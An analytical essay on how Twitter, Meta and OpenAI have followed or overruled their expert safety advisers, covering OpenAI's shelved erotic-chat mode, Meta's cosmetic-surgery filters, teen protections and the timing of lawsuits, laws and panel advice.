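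Serving on Twitter's Trust and Safety Council gave its members no lasting power. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on 12 December the company dissolved the council by email shortly before a scheduled meeting. Later that month, Reuters reported that Twitter had removed a feature that showed suicide-prevention helplines to people searching for related terms. Twitter's head of trust and safety called the removal temporary, and the company restored the feature within about a day of the report. The council might have objected sooner, but the effect of its absence can't be separated from the effects of Musk's other changes, which included dismissing about half of the staff.

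### From public posts to private conversations

Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm to protect other people who might see them. A private conversation with a chatbot has no such audience, so that reason for restricting what a distressed user says doesn't apply. The experts' older advice, that people should be free to admit to self-harm, is easier to apply to a chatbot than to Instagram.

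A chatbot's replies differ from social media posts because the company's own product generates them. Facebook could say it was only hosting a user's words, and its advisers mainly had to decide whether to leave them up. An AI developer's advisers must also decide what a good answer would be. Clinicians and crisis workers know more about that than free speech experts do.

Human rights tests are harder to apply to those answers, because OpenAI changes only what its own product writes when it changes a reply, whereas Meta silences someone when it deletes a post. But freedom of expression also includes the right to seek and receive information. If a teenager asks how to help a suicidal friend, a refusal restricts that right more than an answer with a helpline number would. The answer would therefore do better on the Board's second question, which is whether the company has chosen the least intrusive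 measure.

Some people on the Board want AI developers to adopt this approach. In the comment *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Board member Nossel calls Anthropic's document "about vibes, not rights". The University of Oxford (2026) published a similar criticism, that although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the new one did not clearly include rights such as liberty and freedom of religion. With *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds*, the Oversight Board began a project on a rights-based approach to teenagers' use of chatbots, and it took public comments in May 2026.

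Facebook's experience with detection is also relevant, but a chatbot has different evidence. Facebook's engineers found that reports and comments from friends were the strongest signs that someone was at risk. A chatbot doesn't receive these from a user's friends, though users may tell it things they would never post. The European objection to using software to judge a person's mental health is at least as serious for these private disclosures.

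Outsiders also have fewer ways to notice mistakes with chatbots than with social media. The two Instagram users could appeal because they knew what Meta had removed, and the Board could compare their posts with a sample of more than 18,000 others on the same subject. Someone who gets a vaguer answer from a chatbot may never learn that a classifier caused it, and researchers can usually study only the conversations that users or the company share.

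## When do companies follow their advisers, and when do they overrule them?

Outsiders can tell whether advice changed a company's decision only if they know what the advisers wanted and the company wanted something else. When the two agree, the company might have made the same decision without the advice. Two disputes meet this condition. OpenAI's council opposed erotic chat in ChatGPT, and experts whom Meta consulted objected to Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Both companies' chief executives wanted to go ahead anyway, but only the filters reached users.

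### Erotic chat in ChatGPT

OpenAI was considering erotic content long before it had a council. In a document published in May 2024 on how its models should behave, the company said it was exploring whether it could allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts", Michigan Public reported.

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI named the council's members, who had met in person for the first time the week before. Within hours Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman replied to critics the next day that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the plan to film ratings and said he wanted to help users "without being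 paternalistic".

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The Journal reported that the members unanimously opposed it because erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and minors would find ways to reach it. One member pointed out that some users had killed themselves after becoming deeply attached to the chatbot, and feared that erotica would turn it into a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already made clear to the members that it intended to proceed.

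Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that eight members objected. If that is right, they included Andrew Przybylski, who questions common fears about technology and young people and was still listed as a member that month. His agreement would make it harder to dismiss the objection as habitual caution from people who study online harm.

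The error rate of OpenAI's age-detection system supported the objection about minors. At one point the system mistook about 12% of under-18s for adults. Roughly 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so about 12 million of them could have opened erotic chats. Even a 1% error rate would have meant a million. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. That may be true, but the harm from each error depends on what the adult version contains. A fifteen-year-old whom the system takes for an adult already loses some protections. With erotic chat, they would also have had access to sexual role-play, which OpenAI's rules for teenagers forbid.

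OpenAI seems to have responded to the worry about dependence by changing the design. It planned to train the model to discourage exclusive attachment and encourage users to keep up their real-life relationships, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. It also planned to allow only text at first, though there is no public sign that the council asked for this limit.

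The launch slipped from December 2025 to early 2026, and in early March OpenAI postponed it again, saying it had higher priorities. Futurism reported that OpenAI had told the Journal it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, and the company confirmed this.

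The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other pressures on OpenAI. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project suited the company's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the reputational risk. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

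The project would have ended in January if the council had been in control. But when OpenAI later shelved the feature, it said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment, which was the council's first concern. The Journal had made the disagreement public earlier that month, so investors could read that the company's own experts had warned against the plan, but nobody has shown that this changed investors' minds. The council may have helped stop a feature it had no power to block, or commercial and technical problems may have stopped it regardless.

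Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, also left the company. The Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed her soon after she raised concerns about erotic chat. According to TechRadar, OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". The timing alone doesn't establish whether her objections led to the dismissal.

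Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT still restricted explicit requests and that OpenAI had neither set a launch date for the adult-content option nor cancelled it. OpenAI does not appear to have launched it by early December 2026.

### Might other advisers have approved it?

None of the council's eight members specialised in sexual health or civil liberties, as far as their biographies show. We can only guess how specialists in those fields would have judged the plan.

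A sexual-health specialist might have distinguished an erotic story from an erotic companion. A story requested once is much like a novel, while a companion remembers the user and appears to return their affection, so the council's worry about dependence applies mainly to the companion. The specialist might also have mentioned adults who have few other ways to explore their sexuality, including some disabled people, and the shame that a refusal can cause.

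A civil-liberties advocate would probably have asked, as Meta's Oversight Board does, whether the harm could be prevented without a ban. The advocate might also have disliked asking every adult for identification, which would keep out more teenagers but could create a record linking people's names to their sexual interests.

Either adviser could have disagreed with the rest of the council about adults, but neither would have had an easy answer to the problem of 12 million misclassified teenagers. A broader panel might therefore have recommended that OpenAI offer erotic stories without a companion once the age checks had improved, instead of only giving it a reason to stop, as the existing council did.

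### Meta's cosmetic-surgery filters

Some Instagram filters alter a user's face in photos and videos to look as if a surgeon had made the lips fuller or the nose smaller. In 2019 the company began removing filters that depicted cosmetic surgery, after reports that they harmed mental health, especially among adolescents (Modern Aesthetics told cosmetic doctors about the change in *Insta Update*). Executives then had to decide whether to make the temporary ban permanent.

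The state's complaint in *Massachusetts v. Meta* gives the most detailed account. It presents one side's allegations but quotes internal emails at length. In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice-president of product design, asked senior colleagues to support a permanent ban on the filters, citing mental health experts' concerns. Everyone who replied supported her until the chief technology officer wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, might want to review the plan. Zuckerberg had questioned whether the filters did real harm.

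Staff wrote in a briefing for a meeting with Zuckerberg on 2 April 2020 that Meta had consulted 21 independent experts around the world, who generally agreed that the filters were a cause for concern, particularly for women, young people and anyone with a history of mental health problems. The meeting was cancelled the day before. Zuckerberg then rejected the ban by email, writing that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm.

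Accounts of the consultation differ. Instagram's head of policy had earlier written of nearly 20 outside experts who were "nearly unanimous on the harm". Education Week (2026) reports that at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, said there were 18 and that all had raised concerns. Lanier's account is the strongest of the three, but all describe broad agreement.

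Zuckerberg defended the decision at the trial, testifying that he had reviewed the research and did not find it compelling enough to justify limiting what people could express, according to Feiner (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court*. Meta would not make or recommend the filters itself, but it would let other people create some of them, excluding any that showed surgical markings. Instagram treats sad posts similarly, allowing them but trying not to recommend them. The experts' concerns may therefore have affected how many people saw the filters.

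Zuckerberg's testimony was also more cautious than his email, since having no data is different from finding the data unconvincing. Lanier confronted him with a University of Chicago study, commissioned by Facebook, which suggested that beauty filters harm teenage girls' mental health (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*). Luciano-Adams does not date the study, so Zuckerberg may not have had it in April 2020.

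The Los Angeles Times' *Zuckerberg personally nixed ban on harmful plastic surgery filters, lawsuit claims* (2023) reported that Meta had said in 2023 that it banned filters that "directly promote cosmetic surgery". Massachusetts alleged that filters imitating the effects of surgery were still available in October 2023. Both can be true, since a filter can imitate the effects of surgery without directly promoting it.

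The dispute was largely about how much proof a ban needs. Zuckerberg told the court that he wanted "quite clear evidence" of harm before restricting expression. If that means being 80% sure, then by the threshold rule he considered a needless ban four times worse than leaving a harmful filter in place. Stewart had warned that nobody would have hard data proving causal harm for many years, and she thought Meta should act sooner. An adviser who considered a harmful filter four times worse than a needless ban would ban it when only 20% sure, and so could disagree with Zuckerberg about the ban even if they agreed about the research.

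Six years later, OpenAI did the opposite and cited a similar lack of hard data as a reason to wait, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). Each company seems to have used the missing data to support the choice it preferred. By March 2026, OpenAI had more reasons to wait than Meta had in 2020, including investors who doubted the product and families who were already suing.

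The makeup of Meta's panel may have made its advice easier to reject. The multistate lawsuit described by the Los Angeles Times alleges that Meta consulted the experts about body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance) and eating disorders. Zuckerberg overruled them on grounds of free expression, a subject on which they had no special authority. Altman made a similar argument for erotica, and both men objected to being "paternalistic". If Meta had also asked specialists in free expression, they might have agreed with Zuckerberg. But if they had thought the filters deserved little protection as speech, he would have found the advice much harder to reject.

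### Advice that companies took

OpenAI most clearly accepted advice when future council members helped with its parental controls. OpenAI wrote that their feedback made the alerts feel "caring and respectful" to teenagers and their families. Tone matters because a parent who reads an alert as an accusation may punish a child who needs help.

It is harder to check whether advisers influenced which controls OpenAI built first. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the tools released in September 2025 included Quiet Hours, which lets parents block access at set times. OpenAI has not published the order its advisers recommended, so outsiders have only the company's word that it followed them.

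These examples suggest that companies listen to experts about wording and ignore them about launching a product. Older cases from social media complicate that idea:

| Advice | Company's decision | Would the advice have blocked a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave live broadcasts of suicide attempts up while somebody can still help (Facebook, by 2017) | Followed | No |
| Let users admit to self-harm (Instagram, 2019) | Followed | No |
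| Keep the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters (Meta, 2020) | Rejected, though Meta does not make or recommend them | Yes |
| Choose certain parental controls first and soften the alerts (OpenAI, 2025) | Followed, by OpenAI's account | No |
| Do not launch erotic chat (OpenAI, January 2026) | Rejected at first; shelved in March | Yes |

Facebook followed its advisers' recommendation on live broadcasts, which went far beyond wording. It meant that viewers might watch someone die. The rejected advice differs from the rest because it would have taken away a feature the chief executive wanted to allow.

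Five cases can't establish a rule, especially since they became public in different ways. Companies announce the advice they take, but the public learns about refused advice through lawsuits and leaks. If OpenAI had ignored a suggestion about the tone of its alerts, nobody would have sued and no newspaper would have investigated. Companies may therefore often reject advice on wording without outsiders hearing about it.

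A company that accepts advice may still release a product that doesn't reflect it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media's testers found in October 2026 that some guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as promised.

### Which came first?

Lawsuits and new laws could explain many harm labels without any help from advisers. California's SB 243, for example, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires measures to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors. The table places the main labels beside outside pressure and expert advice:

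| Date | Harm labels and related rules | Lawsuits, inquiries and laws | Panels and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | **Suicide:** OpenAI trains models not to give self-harm instructions | – | – |
| 2024 | **Emotional reliance:** OpenAI discusses it as a risk of GPT-4o (August) | A mother sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son (October) | OpenAI begins working with its physician network |
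| First half of 2025 | – | California legislators consider SB 243 | OpenAI informally consults some future council members during the year |
| August 2025 | **Delusion:** OpenAI describes a gap in handling mania. **Teen romance:** Meta deletes rules allowing romantic chat with children | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI; Reuters questions Meta about its rules | More than 90 physicians have contributed to OpenAI's mental health work |
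| September 2025 | **Suicide:** OpenAI introduces alerts to parents | Federal Trade Commission opens its inquiry (11th) | OpenAI announces the council (2nd) |
| October 2025 | **Delusion and emotional reliance:** OpenAI publishes both as areas of focus (27th) | California's governor signs SB 243 (13th) | OpenAI names the council's members (14th) |
| December 2025 | **Teen romance:** OpenAI bars romantic role-play for under-18s | 42 state attorneys general demand better protection for children | American Psychological Association has reviewed an early draft |
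| January 2026 | – | SB 243 takes effect | Council opposes erotic chat |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves erotic chat | Juries find against Meta (24th and 25th) and Google (25th) | The council's opposition becomes public |
| August 2026 | **Teen romance:** OpenAI bars romantic language in its teen version | – | – |

The dates rule out some explanations. The council did not create OpenAI's first suicide rule, which is more than two years older. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance a year before the Raine lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not first bring the subject to its attention. The council was also formed too late to shape the model that OpenAI released on 3 October 2025, although its future members may have influenced that model informally.

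The evidence that outside pressure changed company rules is strongest for teen romance. Meta deleted its rules only after Reuters asked about them, and no advisory panel is known to have been involved. The cause of OpenAI's ban is less clear. The ban came a week after the attorneys general wrote to technology companies, but the psychologists had seen an early draft, so the letter probably did not start the work. The letter could still have hurried OpenAI or made the final version stricter.

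Coming first does not prove that a panel influenced a rule, though. Companies often know about a lawsuit or a bill months before it becomes official, and may change a rule in advance. The panel and the rule may also have the same cause. After a teenager's death, for example, the parents may sue, legislators may act, and the company may appoint a panel and write a new rule, even if the panel has no effect on the rule.

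OpenAI's own legal exposure explains the end of its erotic chat project better than the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google does, despite the close timing. On 24 March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users, and on 25 March the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes. The news that OpenAI had shelved erotic chat also appeared on 25 March, so the second verdict almost certainly came too late to cause the decision. OpenAI was itself facing lawsuits over users' deaths, which it listed that week among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

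Revenue is another possible explanation, but it fits almost any outcome. It could explain why OpenAI continued after its council objected, since Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal. It could also explain why OpenAI stopped once investors decided that the upside was small. Massachusetts alleges that Meta kept the filters because removing them would reduce the time people spent on Instagram. Zuckerberg testified that the filters were not very popular and that lost use was not a big factor. If he is right, his views on free expression explain the decision better than revenue does.

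Comparing companies under the same law would be a better test than comparing dates. SB 243 applies to every company that runs a companion chatbot in California, so it can't explain why two of them set different rules. Character.AI stopped teenagers from having open-ended chats, while OpenAI barred only romantic ones. Different advisers might explain the difference, but so might the products, because role-play is most of what Character.AI sells and only a small part of how people use ChatGPT.
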